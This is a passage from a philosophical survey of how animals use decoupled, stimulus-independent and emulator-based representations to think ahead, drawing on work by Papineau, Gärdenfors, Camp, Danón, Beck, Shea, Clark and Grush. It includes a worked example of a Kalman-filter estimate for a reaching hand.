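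The earlier action is therefore better evidence of response-outcome learning. To do it less, the rats had to combine two things they had learned separately: that the action was a step towards sucrose, and that sucrose was now unpleasant. A simple link between stimulus and response contains no information about sucrose, so making sucrose unpleasant would not change it. The result is relevant to decoupling because it shows that what the rat wants affects what it does in a given situation. But it is only a first step, because the experiment measures whether the rats do more or less of an action, and Papineau's criterion requires one state to guide different behaviours.

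Papineau's prediction about hunger also needs correcting. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues trained hungry rats to press a lever for food pellets, then tested them when they were less hungry, without giving them any food. Being less hungry had no detectable effect on their pressing unless they had already eaten the pellets in that state. A rat that keeps pressing when it is full may therefore know that pressing brings food, but not yet have learned that the food is worth less to it when it is full.

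Dickinson concludes that the same behaviour can be an action or a habit, depending on how the animal was trained. After extended training, rats can go on pressing a lever at the same rate even when the reward has lost its value. He attributes this to the rats no longer experiencing a correlation between how much they press and how much reward they get, rather than to the amount of training itself. A researcher who finds a decoupled state in one rat therefore cannot assume that another rat pressing the same lever has one too.

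### What the rats put together

In *Human Minds*, Papineau describes an experiment by Dickinson and Dawson in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for dry pellets and pull a chain for a sucrose solution. Both rewards relieved hunger, but only the solution could relieve thirst. When the rats were thirsty, they did not at first favour the chain, but they did once they had drunk the solution while thirsty, even well away from the apparatus. They did so although neither they nor their ancestors had ever quenched a thirst by pulling a chain.

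Dickinson thinks the rats reasoned with something like sentences, from "pulling the chain brings sucrose" and "sucrose quenches thirst" to "pull the chain". Papineau agrees that they drew an inference but thinks a simpler mechanism could have produced it. During training, the sucrose solution came just before relief from hunger, so on his account the rats came to want it for its own sake and to pull the chain when they wanted it. Drinking it while thirsty then made thirst trigger that want, so thirst led them to pull the chain. Both accounts predict the same behaviour, so the experiment cannot show which is right.

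Even the simpler account counts against Sterelny's view that decoupling evolved late. Sterelny explains results like these by proposing that rats have many specific drives and that their learned responses are sensitive to these drives. Papineau points out that this amounts to response-outcome learning, so Sterelny should accept that rats have a significant degree of decoupling.

Yet Papineau also agrees with Sterelny that the rats' knowledge of causes is not decoupled. The two verdicts are compatible because they concern different states. A rat's perception of a bell is a passing change in its senses, available to any behaviour that can use it. Its knowledge that pressing brings food may be only a tendency to press when hungry, which no other behaviour can draw on. If so, giving the rats more tasks would not reveal hidden flexibility, because the limit lies in how they store what they know.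 Papineau suspects that most animals store most of their general knowledge of causes this way. He leaves open whether only the human lineage moved beyond it, and the rat experiments do not settle the question.

### Decoupled states in almost every animal

Christensen concludes that decoupled states, properly understood, are ubiquitous among multicellular animals. This conclusion threatens the definition because, according to Walmsley, it means that Sterelny's most complex kind of control evolved as early as the nervous system.

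If nearly every animal with a nervous system has decoupled states, then either nearly all of these animals have beliefs or decoupled states do not distinguish animals with beliefs from those that only react. This makes it hard to avoid Christensen's other conclusion, that the definition does not capture what makes a state belief-like. Sterelny could reply that only a high degree of decoupling amounts to belief, but he has not said how high it must be.

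Christensen still thinks that some of Sterelny's key ideas are right or nearly right. In an earlier project summary, *Model-based representation as the basis for the emergence of representationally mediated flexibility*, Christensen (2008) set out to explain flexible cognition through representations that work as models. He described this as a generalisation of the psychologist Edward Tolman's concept of a cognitive map. Christensen starts from the kind of representation an animal has and asks what flexibility it makes possible, whereas Sterelny's definition starts from the flexibility.

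### States that combine

Starzak and Newen, in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, keep Sterelny's idea of decoupling but add to it. They answer an old argument that nobody is justified in ascribing beliefs to animals because nobody can say exactly what an animal believes. The philosopher Donald Davidson held that to believe there is a squirrel in a tree, a dog would need endless further beliefs about squirrels and trees. Starzak and Newen reply that people also describe one another's beliefs only approximately. A mother can say her son came home crying because he thinks Ms. Sanchez is too strict, even if the boy doesn't know his teacher's name. They also argue that a researcher can find out whether an animal has beliefs before knowing what they are, by studying how it uses information across many behaviours.

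On their account, a belief has to meet three conditions:

- It is sufficiently decoupled from motives, and can combine with other information and with different motives.
- It has some internal structure, typically with parts that stand for things such as objects and their properties.
- It belongs to a system that takes in new information, sorts it into categories and corrects itself when the evidence changes.

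The example of the piping plover shows why learning alone is not enough. When a predator on foot approaches its nest, the bird pretends to have a broken wing, lures the predator away and then flies off. It can learn that particular people are harmless and stop performing for them. But this learning changes only what triggers the display, which is still the bird's only response once it has identified a predator in these circumstances.

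Starzak and Newen say that vervets use what they know about social relations much more flexibly than their representations of eagles, snakes and leopards, which are tightly coupled to particular escape responses. Sterelny, however, used a vervet's recognition of an eagle as his first example of response breadth. The disagreement suggests that a count of responses depends too much on how finely the observer divides them. For example, hiding in a bush and watching the sky could be two responses or two versions of one defence.

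The account is less successful with memory. Starzak and Newen treat the delay between storing information and acting on it as evidence that the stored state is decoupled, but they concede that the state might drive only one type of behaviour. A delay loosens the state's tie to what the animal sensed when it stored the information, but not its tie to a particular response. If an animal can use a memory only to find food, that memory is not response-decoupled, however long the animal waits. Even stimulus-decoupling would require more than a delay, because a present cue might revive the memory.

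Their main example is a rat in a maze with eight arms. It can learn that if it finds ordinary food in arm 2 in the morning, it will find chocolate in arm 7 at midday. They argue that this is more than a fixed routine, because the rat's state has separate components for the type of food, the place and the time, which can combine in new ways. Rats can also learn to treat the maze as two independent systems of three arms each, with two arms left over. This is good evidence that rats can combine pieces of information, but weaker evidence that they can combine information with different motives, since they use all this knowledge to find food.

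Starzak and Newen, like Sterelny, treat belief as a matter of degree. They think complete decoupling is probably a misleading ideal even for people, and in a footnote they extend belief to the honeybee's dance, which Millikan treats as a pushmi-pullyu signal. Because their account is graded, it can accommodate the decoupled states that Christensen considers ubiquitous.

### What this implies about thinking ahead

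To compare two actions before trying either, an animal needs information that is not tied to just one of them. A monkey predicting what would happen if it ran left, and what would happen if it ran right, would have to use the eagle's position in both predictions. Some degree of response-decoupling therefore seems necessary for offline hypothesis testing. Finding that an animal had only detection systems would be strong evidence that it does not choose actions by predicting their results.

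Response-decoupled states are weak evidence that an animal predicts the results of its actions. On Papineau's account, the thirsty rats choose the right action for a new purpose without predicting anything. Thirst triggers a want, and the want triggers a movement. The rat does not represent what would happen if it pulled the chain and compare this with what would happen if it pressed the lever.

The motivational criterion can also exclude animals that think ahead. An animal might predict where each of several escape routes would lead and take the safest, but be able to use these predictions only to escape. It tests its options in advance, yet its predictions are not belief-like in Papineau's sense because they serve a single motive. Evidence of thinking ahead must show that the animal represents the result of an action it has not yet taken, and that the represented result affects which action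 it takes. This representation need not be stimulus-decoupled, since the sight of an eagle may prompt it.

Papineau doubts that picturing a result is enough to make an animal act on it. He illustrates this, without offering it as evidence, with a second-hand story about monkeys at a research station in Puerto Rico. Their trainers sometimes put coconuts in the camp fire, where they burst open, and the monkeys ate the flesh but seemed unable to learn that they could put coconuts in the fire themselves. Papineau argues that if seeing this happen does not lead a monkey to act, imagining it will not either, because he takes imagining to be a fainter version of seeing. He concludes that imagination can guide choice only in creatures that can already learn from watching others what an action achieves. The argument is less convincing when an animal imagines its own action, because the monkeys at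 the fire were watching someone else's. Recordings from rats whose brains represent places they are not in offer a more direct way to look for animals imagining their own actions.

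## Gärdenfors and Camp: thinking about what nothing present has prompted

The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors and the philosopher Elisabeth Camp ask what makes an animal's internal state active, while Sterelny and his critics mostly ask what the animal can do with it. Stimulus-decoupling concerns the difference between an animal that thinks of food only when it sees or smells a sign of food and one that can think of food at any time, even if both can use the thought in many ways.

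### A snake and a cat

Gärdenfors takes his opening example from the ethologist Sverre Sjölander. A snake hunting a mouse uses three senses, one after another. It aims its strike by sight or by sensing heat. The bitten mouse usually runs some distance before it dies, and the snake finds it by smell. Even if the mouse dies in plain sight, the snake follows the scent trail. To swallow the mouse, the snake must then find its head, which it does by touch alone, although sight or smell would also work. The three systems exchange no information, except that one takes over when another has finished. Gärdenfors concludes that the snake has no unified representation of a mouse.

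A cat combines information from its eyes, ears, nose and paws. When a mouse disappears behind one side of a curtain, the cat expects it to come out at the other side. A cat will also wait at a mouse-hole when it cannot sense the mouse. Gärdenfors uses "representation" for whatever adds information to what the senses supply. Here the added information is that the mouse is still in the hole, which is wrong if the mouse has left by another one.

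The cat's state does not depend on any one sense, so it is a case of robust tracking. It need not be stimulus-decoupled, because the cat may have watched the mouse run into the hole a minute earlier.

### Cued and detached representations

Gärdenfors calls a representation cued if it stands for something in the animal's current situation, or if something in a recent situation triggered it. A cat that hears crunching in a closet and comes to believe there is a mouse inside has a cued representation. Gärdenfors also counts delayed responses as cued, as when an animal sees someone hide food, has to wait, and then goes to the right place. A detached representation can stand for something that is not present and that no recent situation has brought to mind. An example is a memory that an animal can recall regardless of the context in which it was formed. Gärdenfors draws no sharp line between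 the two and allows for degrees of detachment.

These definitions conflate what a representation is about with what made it active. In Gärdenfors's example, a chimpanzee represented a termite-fishing stick that did not exist yet. But the chimpanzee had just been at the termite hill, and seeing the hill may have made it think of a stick. If so, the representation counts as cued under Gärdenfors's definition, although he offers it as a clear case of a detached one.

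Danón (2022) describes a better example in *Conceptual recombination and stimulus-independence in non-human animals*. Observers in the Goualougo Triangle, a forest in the Republic of the Congo, have recorded chimpanzees arriving at termite nests with tools already made. The chimpanzees use one stick to puncture the ground and another to fish for termites through the hole. If they chose these tools before they could see the nest, the sight of it did not prompt the choice, though hunger or a familiar route might have.

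### The inner environment

Gärdenfors calls the whole system of an animal's detached representations its "inner environment". He takes the phrase from Dennett and the idea from Craik's small-scale model. The inner environment includes information about how things move and change, which the animal needs to work out what its actions would lead to. It also has to match the world reasonably well because, as Gärdenfors remarks, a monkey that imagines a branch where there is none will soon be dead.

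Gärdenfors guesses that inner environments appeared with the neocortex, roughly when mammals did, and that birds have something similar. He points out that rats find efficient routes through mazes, and mammals play and seem to dream while reptiles do neither. To test whether an animal has an inner environment of places, he suggests removing an obstacle and seeing whether the animal takes the shortcut this opens. Taking it would be good evidence that the animal knows the layout, but the sight of the open path could have activated that knowledge. Dreaming is better evidence of activity without a stimulus, since a sleeping animal takes in little from its surroundings. However, it does not show that the animal uses such activity to choose what to do.

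Gärdenfors takes his criterion for planning from the cognitive scientist Agneta Gulz. An animal plans if it represents a starting situation and a goal, and can generate a representation of a partially ordered set of its own actions that leads from the situation to the goal. "Partially ordered" means that some steps must come before others, while the order of the rest is open. Gärdenfors adds that the goal and the actions must be detached, because otherwise "the animal has no choice". If each action came to mind only when its own stimulus occurred, the animal's surroundings would determine which action it took.

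This argument does not support so strict a requirement. A monkey looking at a gap between two trees can compare a jump with a detour even if the gap prompted both ideas, as long as seeing the gap does not determine which action it takes. It needs detached representations to plan for a place or time whose cues are absent, as the chimpanzees that carry tools seem to do.

Gärdenfors also separates planning for present needs from planning for future ones. A hungry animal needs only a cued representation of its hunger, but an animal that saves food because it expects to be hungry tomorrow needs a detached one. A squirrel that stores nuts does not count as planning ahead, because it goes on gathering even if someone fills its store. In 1995 Gärdenfors saw no evidence that any species except humans could plan for future needs. Danón cites several later studies that undermine this claim by crediting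 animals with plans for the future. In one, from 2006, Mulcahy and Call found that apes saved tools they would need later.

### What a creature can think, and what makes it think so

Camp's paper *Putting Thoughts to Work* (2009) asks what it takes to have concepts. One influential answer is the Generality Constraint, which Gareth Evans proposed in 1982. Under this constraint, someone who can think that the dog is wet and that the fence is white must also be able to think that the dog is white and that the fence is wet. On this view, thoughts have parts that the thinker can reuse in other thoughts. Danón notes that a strict version, which requires a thinker to be able to combine its concepts in every admissible way, would probably rule out concepts in other animals. Camp treats the ability as a matter of degree, and counts representations as concepts in a minimal sense if the creature can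 recombine them in some ways.

Camp then distinguishes the range of thoughts a creature can have from what controls which one it has now. The honeybee shows why this distinction matters. A forager that returns to the hive runs in a straight line while waggling, loops back to the start and repeats the run. How long each run lasts corresponds to the food's distance, and its angle from the vertical corresponds to the food's direction relative to the sun. The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that bees can represent nectar as 200 metres north of the hive or 400 metres south of it, and also the hive as 200 metres north of the nectar. If he is right, bees recombine their representations quite systematically, and they represent food that they cannot sense.

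But a bee seems to have such a thought only when something triggers it, such as a dance or a need for food. Gärdenfors similarly observes that nobody has seen a dancing bee signal the distance or direction of a place unless the bee was coming from or going to that place.

Camp calls the bee's ability "causal-counterfactual" recombination. The bee can represent nectar to the south in the sense that it would do so if it encountered the right dance. Camp describes creatures with only this ability as "passive reactors". A creature capable of spontaneous recombination can put a thought together without a stimulus to prompt it. A beekeeper, for example, can wonder whether there is clover to the south when nothing suggests that there is. A bee and a beekeeper could in principle have the same possible thoughts about nectar and still differ in this way.

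The difference affects which options a creature can test in advance. A bee that has followed one dance to the north cannot consider whether flying south would be better unless another dance prompts it to think of the south. The beekeeper can also consider options that nothing in the surroundings has suggested.

Many philosophers have held that only creatures with language have concepts, and some have required a thinker to understand that its own beliefs could be mistaken. Camp thinks neither is necessary, because working out how to reach a goal already requires spontaneous recombination. Danón quotes Camp and Eli Shupe's 2017 account of such reasoning, in which an animal intends to bring about something that does not yet exist, and that it does not want for its own sake, because this will help it reach its goal. A chimpanzee making a fishing stick has to represent a twig without leaves and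 what such a twig would let it do. It can do this without words and without thinking about its own beliefs. Camp and Shupe think there is substantial evidence, though open to dispute, that rodents, primates and birds of the crow family reason in this way.

Camp and Shupe call the representations involved "decoupled" in another sense, meaning that the animal can keep the imagined situation in mind together with the actual one without confusing the two. The chimpanzee must not treat the leafy twig in its hand as if it were already bare. An animal needs this separation to test an action in advance, but could manage it even if the twig in front of it had prompted the whole train of thought.

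Temple (2017), in *Answering Dreyfus's Challenge*, keeps Camp's account of concepts but argues that it cannot by itself explain what is distinctive about human rationality. Temple therefore combines it with the philosopher John Haugeland's theory of objectivity. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't count against Camp's main distinction, because a creature could form a thought unprompted without being able to judge whether it had good reasons to believe it.

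### Hunger and other prompts

If any cause counts as a prompt, no thought is unprompted. Someone lying in a dark, quiet room may remember a holiday because they were thinking about money a moment before. If only stimuli from outside the body count, too many thoughts are unprompted. If a bee represented the same patch of clover every time it was hungry, its thought would count as spontaneous, although hunger controlled it completely.

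Camp, Danón and Gärdenfors treat internal needs differently. Camp counts them as stimuli, and says that creatures with basic cognition can think only about what external stimuli indicate or about what would "immediately satisfy a present internal stimulus, like hunger or thirst". Danón leaves internal stimuli out, and admits that this makes her classification partial. Gärdenfors allows that a present need can start a plan, as long as the goal and the actions are detached.

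The word "immediately" in Camp's description suggests a reasonable solution. Eating termites would satisfy a chimpanzee's hunger directly, but having a stick would not. Hunger might prompt the chimpanzee to think without determining that it thinks of a stick rather than a stone or a fig tree. It is then more useful to ask how far the prompt determines the thought than whether there was a prompt. This also fits Gärdenfors's view that detachment comes in degrees.

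The solution has a weakness, because learning can supply what the prompt leaves open. If a chimpanzee has fished for termites hundreds of times, hunger on a certain path may bring a stick to mind as automatically as a dance brings nectar to mind in a bee. An observer who saw only one trip could not distinguish this from a spontaneous thought.

The philosopher Quilty-Dunn objects that the meaning of stimulus-dependence is unclear, and denies that having a concept requires stimulus-independence. On his view, concepts are representations of a certain sort, and having them requires no particular ability to use them. He argues that perception contains structured, conceptual representations of objects, which develop before a creature can use them in inference. If he is right, the fact that an animal never thinks about absent things does not show that it lacks concepts. Researchers could still ask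 whether the animal can activate its concepts without a stimulus, which is the ability that matters for thinking ahead.

### Four kinds of recombination

Danón divides each of Camp's two kinds of recombination in two.

| Kind | When the animal can form a thought | Danón's example |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow causal-counterfactual | Only when it senses something indicating that the thought is true here and now | Shorebirds that judge the danger from a predator in view |
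| Broad causal-counterfactual | When something present indicates a past, future or distant state of affairs | Honeybees that follow a dance |
| Lean spontaneous | Whatever stimuli are present, but only about things it has experienced or represents innately | Chimpanzees that carry tools to a termite nest |
| Robust spontaneous | Whatever stimuli are present, including about things it has never experienced | Crows and rooks that bend wire into hooks |

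The shorebirds are American avocets and black-necked stilts. Sordahl found that birds with eggs reacted more aggressively to gulls, which eat eggs, and that birds with chicks reacted more aggressively to herons, which eat chicks. Birds that had lost their nests or broods did not react to predators. Danón infers that the birds represent both the predator and the kind of danger it poses. But as far as anyone knows, they do this only when a predator is present.

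Danón's evidence for lean spontaneous recombination includes an experiment by Martin-Ordas and colleagues (2010). Great apes watched an experimenter hide frozen juice and a grape in two of three places. They preferred the juice, but it melted within an hour. They chose the juice after five minutes but the grape after an hour. Danón argues that they recalled the food spontaneously, because nothing present at the test indicated what had happened earlier. But the hiding places themselves could have prompted the memory. The experiment shows that the apes knew things they could not see, including that the juice would no longer be good, but it does not show that they would have thought of the food away from the hiding places.

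In an experiment by Weir and colleagues (2002), two New Caledonian crows had to lift a small bucket of food out of a vertical tube, and could choose between a hooked wire and a straight one. On the fifth trial the male removed the hooked wire. The female tried the straight one without success, then bent it into a hook and pulled up the bucket. She did the same on most later trials when she had only straight wire. Since she had no known experience of bending wire, Danón concludes that she combined her concepts in a way that went beyond what she had learned.

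Later work weakens this conclusion. In 2016 Christian Rutz and colleagues reported that wild-caught crows of the same species often bend flexible plant stems while making tools, so the female may have applied a familiar technique to a new material. The rooks are harder to explain this way. Rooks do not make tools in the wild, but all four hand-reared rooks that Bird and Emery (2009) tested bent wire into hooks to get the food.

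Even if the rooks' solution was new, the wire and the bucket were in front of them and could have prompted it. Novelty and freedom from prompting are different properties, but the top level of Danón's scale combines them, so the scale has no level for an animal that can think of something new only when it faces a problem. Such an animal might still test actions in advance. A rook would be doing so if it predicted what a hook would do before bending the wire, even if it couldn't think about hooks at any other time. An animal that recalls old meals at random moments depends less on its surroundings, but it isn't testing actions.

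### Starting a state and keeping it going

The philosopher Jacob Beck uses stimulus-dependence for another purpose, to separate perception from cognition. In *Border Disputes*, Clarke and Beck (2023) distinguish two kinds of account. The first starts with thought and explains how it differs from perception. The second, which includes Beck's own, starts with perception and explains how it differs from everything after it, including memory and imagination.

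In *Between Perception and Thought*, Beck explains that a perceptual state needs present stimulation of the senses to continue. Vision needs light on the retina, so people can't see in the dark, though they can still think, remember and visualise. The philosopher Ned Block objects that the simplest judgements about what one sees depend on the stimulus just as much as seeing does. Beck replies that these judgements need the stimulus only to begin. Someone who looks at Times Square and then closes their eyes stops seeing it, but can keep the judgements they have just formed about it.

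Beck's stimulus-independence is weaker than Gärdenfors's detachment. Beck counts the judgement about Times Square as stimulus-independent because it can outlast the sight, but on Gärdenfors's account it is cued, because the sight triggered it. The same goes for the cat's belief about the mouse in the hole. A state can therefore pass Beck's test without being stimulus-decoupled, and evidence that an animal can keep something in mind does not show that it can bring it to mind unprompted.

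Beck's long-tailed hummingbird shows how much an animal might achieve with states that pass his test. The bird often flies more than half a kilometre for nectar. If it returns to a flower too soon, the flower will be empty, and if it waits too long, a competitor may have drunk the nectar. To time its visits well, the bird needs to multiply the rate at which a flower refills by the time since the flower was last emptied. A flower that produces two drops an hour and was empty three hours ago should hold about six. Experimenters using artificial flowers found that hummingbirds optimise their visits this way. Beck thinks they can do it with approximate representations of quantities, without anything like sentences in the head. The flower is out of sight, so the estimate is not perception. But hunger might trigger the estimate every time, and then it would not be spontaneous by Camp's standard.

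Quilty-Dunn objected that Beck's criterion rules out by definition that the visual system uses concepts, when experiments should settle whether it does. Beck answers that he designed the criterion to fit evidence that perception does not use them, but he has since changed his account in a way that avoids the problem. In *An adverbialist approach to the perception-cognition distinction*, he and O'Callaghan develop the view that perception and cognition differ in how a creature exercises its capacities, and that one capacity can belong to both. Watching a couch go through a doorway and visualising it doing so involve many of the same mechanisms, but the capacity works perceptually in the first case and cognitively in the second. This is an improvement because a mechanism that normally responds to stimuli may also be able to run without them, and researchers can find out only by observing it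 when the stimulus is missing.

### Calling up a simulation

Shea (2024), in *Concepts at the Interface*, looks at human deliberation to explain how a thinker could activate such mechanisms without the usual stimulus. He concentrates on the offline use of concepts, when someone works out what to do later or draws a new conclusion. "Offline" here means mainly that current sensory input does not drive the thinking.

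For Shea, a concept is a part that a thinker can combine with others in deliberate thought, and it also gives access to a varied store of information. Someone deciding which sport to play this week can use the concept of sport to recall facts about different games, simulate the movements involved and estimate how enjoyable they would be. Much of this relies on systems specialised for perception, movement and emotion, which the concept lets the thinker use when there is no game to watch or play.

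Combining concepts can also produce simulations of things nobody has experienced. Shea asks his readers to imagine a skiing crab in a graduation gown. Most people can, and can also work out what the crab is doing with its claws, although the description does not mention them. This is robust spontaneous recombination in Danón's sense, except that Shea's sentence prompted it, much as a user's request prompts a language model. The sentence made readers think of a crab on skis, but they imagined the rest of the scene themselves.

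Shea also explains how such simulations could guide a choice. On entering a party, he might consider joining the nearest group, realise that the conversation could be tense, and take a more awkward route through the room. Different systems represent the physical difficulty of the route and the emotional strain of the conversation, and conscious thought brings the two together so that he can weigh them. He suspects that other species deliberate much less than humans, or not at all. Even so, an animal without concepts of this kind might run a simulation if something other than deliberate thought could start it. Either way, the simulation depends on sensory and motor systems that can produce useful predictions while the body stays still.

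## Clark and Grush: internal models that run without the body, and critics who see no need for them

The philosophers Andy Clark and Rick Grush think the brain's ability to predict while the body stays still grew out of the more ordinary task of controlling a moving limb. A fast reach is nearly over before the brain gets much sensory feedback about it. *Computational Thinkers*, a set of lecture slides based on their work, gives 200 to 500 milliseconds as the minimum delay before the brain can use information from the arm. Yet people seem to correct a reach within its first 70 milliseconds, before any feedback could have had an effect. An operator at a chemical plant faces a similar problem, because waiting for a reading before adding an ingredient may mean adding it too late.

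### How an emulator works

Clark and Grush's solution is an emulator, an internal model that predicts the sensory result of a motor command. When the brain sends a command to the arm, it also sends a copy to the emulator, which combines it with its latest estimate of the arm's position to predict what the senses will report. This prediction is available before the real sensation because no signal has to travel to the arm and back. When the sensation arrives, the brain uses it to correct the estimate.

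Grush (2004), in *The emulation theory of representation*, describes the correction with a Kalman filter, a method engineers use to estimate the state of a system from imperfect measurements. For a hand moving along a line, the rule has two steps:

predicted position = last estimate + commanded movement

corrected estimate = predicted position + K × (sensed position − expected sensation)

The gain, K, sets how much of the error the brain uses to correct its estimate. At 0 the brain ignores the senses, and at 1 it adjusts the estimate to remove the whole error. Grush's general version also allows for changes that happen without a command, such as an arm continuing to swing.

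The best gain depends on how reliable the prediction is relative to the senses. In the simplest case, the gain is K = P / (P + R), where P is the variance of the prediction's errors and R is the variance of the senses' errors. K is 0.5 if the two variances are equal, and 0.2 if R is four times as large as P. Grush compares this to a ship's navigators, who calculate where the ship should be from its last position, speed and rudder angle, and then take bearings on landmarks. They should rely mostly on the calculation when the water is calm and their instruments are poor, and mostly on the bearings when currents are strong and unpredictable and their instruments are good.

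Suppose someone reaches forward with commands that should move the hand 10 cm every 100 milliseconds. A sleeve catches the arm at the start, so the first command moves the hand only 6 cm. Sensations arrive 200 milliseconds late, and the gain is 0.5. To allow for the delay, the emulator compares each sensation with its estimate of where the hand was 200 milliseconds earlier, then shifts that estimate and all later ones by the same correction.

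| Time (ms) | Actual position (cm) | Predicted position (cm) | Sensed position, 200 ms old (cm) | Expected sensation (cm) | Corrected estimate (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 200 | 16 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 300 | 26 | 30 | 6 | 10 | 28 |
| 400 | 36 | 38 | 16 | 18 | 37 |
| 500 | 46 | 47 | 26 | 27 | 46.5 |

At 300 milliseconds, the first sensation of movement arrives late and puts the hand at 6 cm, where the emulator had predicted 10 cm. The brain subtracts half of this 4 cm error from its prediction of the hand's current position, lowering it from 30 cm to 28 cm. The hand is actually at 26 cm, so the corrected estimate is 2 cm too far forward. A brain that treated the late sensation as current would be wrong by 20 cm, and one that used only predictions would stay wrong by 4 cm for the rest of the reach.

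An experiment by Wolpert, Ghahramani and Jordan (1995) suggests that people do something like this. Subjects moved a hand they could not see and then judged where it was. They overestimated how far it had gone, and the overestimate grew with the duration of the movement up to about a second, then shrank. Grush explains that early estimates rely almost entirely on prediction, so errors build up until feedback starts to correct them. Neither prediction alone nor sensation alone fitted the results. This is good evidence that the brain combines the two during a movement, but it does not show that the brain can make the predictions while the body is still.

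### Turning the emulator into imagery

On Grush's account, the brain produces imagery by setting the gain to zero and stopping the motor command from reaching the muscles. Copies of the same five commands then produce estimates of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 cm while the hand stays at 0. Both changes are necessary. If the gain stayed at 0.5, feedback from the motionless hand would pull the estimates back toward 0. If the command still reached the muscles, the arm would move without sensory correction. The emulator is therefore offline in both senses, cut off from current sensory input and from action.

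In *An introduction to the main principles of emulation*, Grush (2002) describes using such imagery to choose between possible movements by assessing the outcome of each. Suppose a glass stands 45 cm away. Five imagined commands take the hand to 50 cm and knock the glass over, while four take it to 40 cm. Someone who runs both sequences and chooses the shorter one because of the predicted results has tested a hypothesis offline. But the senses cannot correct an offline run. If the sleeve catches the arm again during the actual movement, four commands will move the hand only 36 cm, not the 40 cm imagined.

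According to *Computational Thinkers*, a robot designed by Mel (1986) moved around a simulated world of wire-frame shapes and learned to predict its next visual image from the current image and its motor command. It could then block its visual input, turn off its walking and issue the commands anyway. The same circuit then produced a series of views as if the robot were walking around an object. The robot shows that the mechanism can work, but not whether brains use it.

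Brain scans show activity in many motor areas when people imagine moving, and imagined movements take about as long as real ones. These findings fit Grush's theory, but they also fit the rival theory that imagery is just the motor areas running without the body. Grush objects that a motor command is not a sensation, so something has to translate the command into a sensation. Similarly, a pilot who moves her hands and feet without an aircraft or flight simulator gets no instrument readings. Grush also points out that amputees who cannot move their phantom limb often had paralysis in the real limb before the operation, so their emulators may have learned that commands produce no movement. They still seem able to plan the movements they cannot feel. This evidence is suggestive, but Grush takes the pattern from a colleague's personal communication and says it has exceptions.

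### What an inner state must do to stand in for something

Clark and Grush set out a position called minimal robust representationalism in *Towards a Cognitive Robotics* (1999). On this view, an inner state represents something outside the nervous system if its role is to stand in for that thing, not just to carry information about it. They describe such a state as a "decoupleable surrogate" that does not need a constant physical link to what it represents (quoted in Gallagher 2015, *Re-presenting representations*). In the reaching example, the estimate of 20 cm stands in for the hand's position before any sensory feedback about it arrives.

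The view is minimal because the stand-ins need not resemble sentences or belong to an all-purpose code. They can be continuous quantities closely tied to a particular body. The view is meant to be robust because calling the stand-ins representations should help explain how the system works. For example, if a unit in the emulator stands for the elbow's angle, this explains why it connects as it does to a unit that stands for the arm's inertia.

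Clark and Grush make such stand-ins the mark of a cognitive robot because they let it disconnect from the things that matter to it and work on a model instead. A robot without stand-ins may perform very well, but only by continuously interacting with those things. In an earlier paper, Grush had defined cognitive agents as those that can switch between the real environment and a model of it to reason about what certain actions would do, which comes close to defining cognition as offline hypothesis testing. One attraction of the theory is that the model would already have been useful for smooth movement, so evolution would not have had to build it for planning.

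Here, "decoupleable" has a third meaning, in addition to the two distinguished so far: a state is decoupleable if it can go on doing its job when its connection to the thing it represents is cut. An imagined reach can be decoupleable in this sense even if the sight of the glass prompted it and it is useful only for guiding reaches.

### Emulators that run only during movement

Some animals might have emulators that work only while the animal is moving. These can be counted as representational because they predict a state of the body that does not exist yet. Gallagher replies that such an emulator anticipates the next sensation but also follows from the last one. It depends on the current motor command and on continuing perception of the arm and its target, so he sees it as part of the movement rather than a stand-in for it. Clark and Grush concede much of this, saying that the states involved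 in basic motor emulation "are not fully decouplable from ongoing environmental input" and so fall short of full-blooded representation.

The philosopher Mark Rowlands suggests a way to avoid the concession. He says that if a cricketer's fingers point up when they should point down to catch the ball, they have misrepresented its path, and that a representation needs no more decoupling than this. Gallagher answers that misrepresenting is different from being offline, because someone who imagines a catch is not making a mistake about one. He is right that these are different abilities, and thinking ahead requires the ability to represent things offline.

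An emulator of this kind cannot test options, whether or not it represents anything. It receives a copy of the command that the muscles are already carrying out, so it predicts only the result of an action the animal has begun. To compare two possible reaches, the animal must be able to send the emulator a command without acting on it.

### The dynamical critics

Supporters of the dynamical approach to cognition doubt that stand-ins are needed. Haselager, de Groot and van Rappard (2003), in *Representationalism versus anti-representationalism*, describe the approach as treating behaviour as the result of complex interactions between brain, body and environment. Its best-known example comes from the philosopher Tim van Gelder, who in 1995 compared cognition to the governor that James Watt used to keep a steam engine at a steady speed. Two weighted arms hang from a spindle that the engine turns.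 When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and close a valve, which reduces the steam and slows the engine. The governor does this without measuring the speed, comparing it with a target or calculating a correction, as a different device might. The arms and the engine continuously affect each other, and van Gelder argued that this relation is too close and too complex to describe as one thing representing another.

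The cognitive scientist Randall Beer applied the same approach to simulated agents. In a model he analysed in 2003, objects fall towards an agent that can move only left and right and has to catch circles and avoid diamonds. Beer used simulated evolution to set the connections in the small neural network that links the agent's distance sensors to its motors. The agent centres itself under the object, moves back and forth beneath it, and gradually either settles there or veers away, rather than identifying the shape, storing the result and then choosing a movement. Beer explained this behaviour with equations that covered the network, the body and the falling object together. He did not need an internal label for "circle", because the decision developed over the whole movement.

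The philosopher Anthony Chemero grants that one can often describe such systems in representational terms, but argues that the description adds nothing once the equations explain the behaviour. This objection also applies to emulators, since an emulator is a small dynamical system connected to a larger one. Clark and Grush accept this and say the question is which description is more useful to science. *Computational Thinkers* gives three reasons to prefer the representational description: it explains why the circuit has the dynamics it has, it identifies other circuits that could do the same job, and it leads researchers to ask which parts of the brain use the information.

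These are good reasons to keep the representational description, but only the first depends on the emulator having parts that stand for parts of the body. Grush allows that an emulator could be a lookup table, a long list that pairs past commands with their results. Such a table would have no unit for the elbow's angle, but an animal could still use it to compare two reaches. The animal can test an action this way as long as the predictions are accurate enough and it uses them to choose.

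### Coping with what is absent

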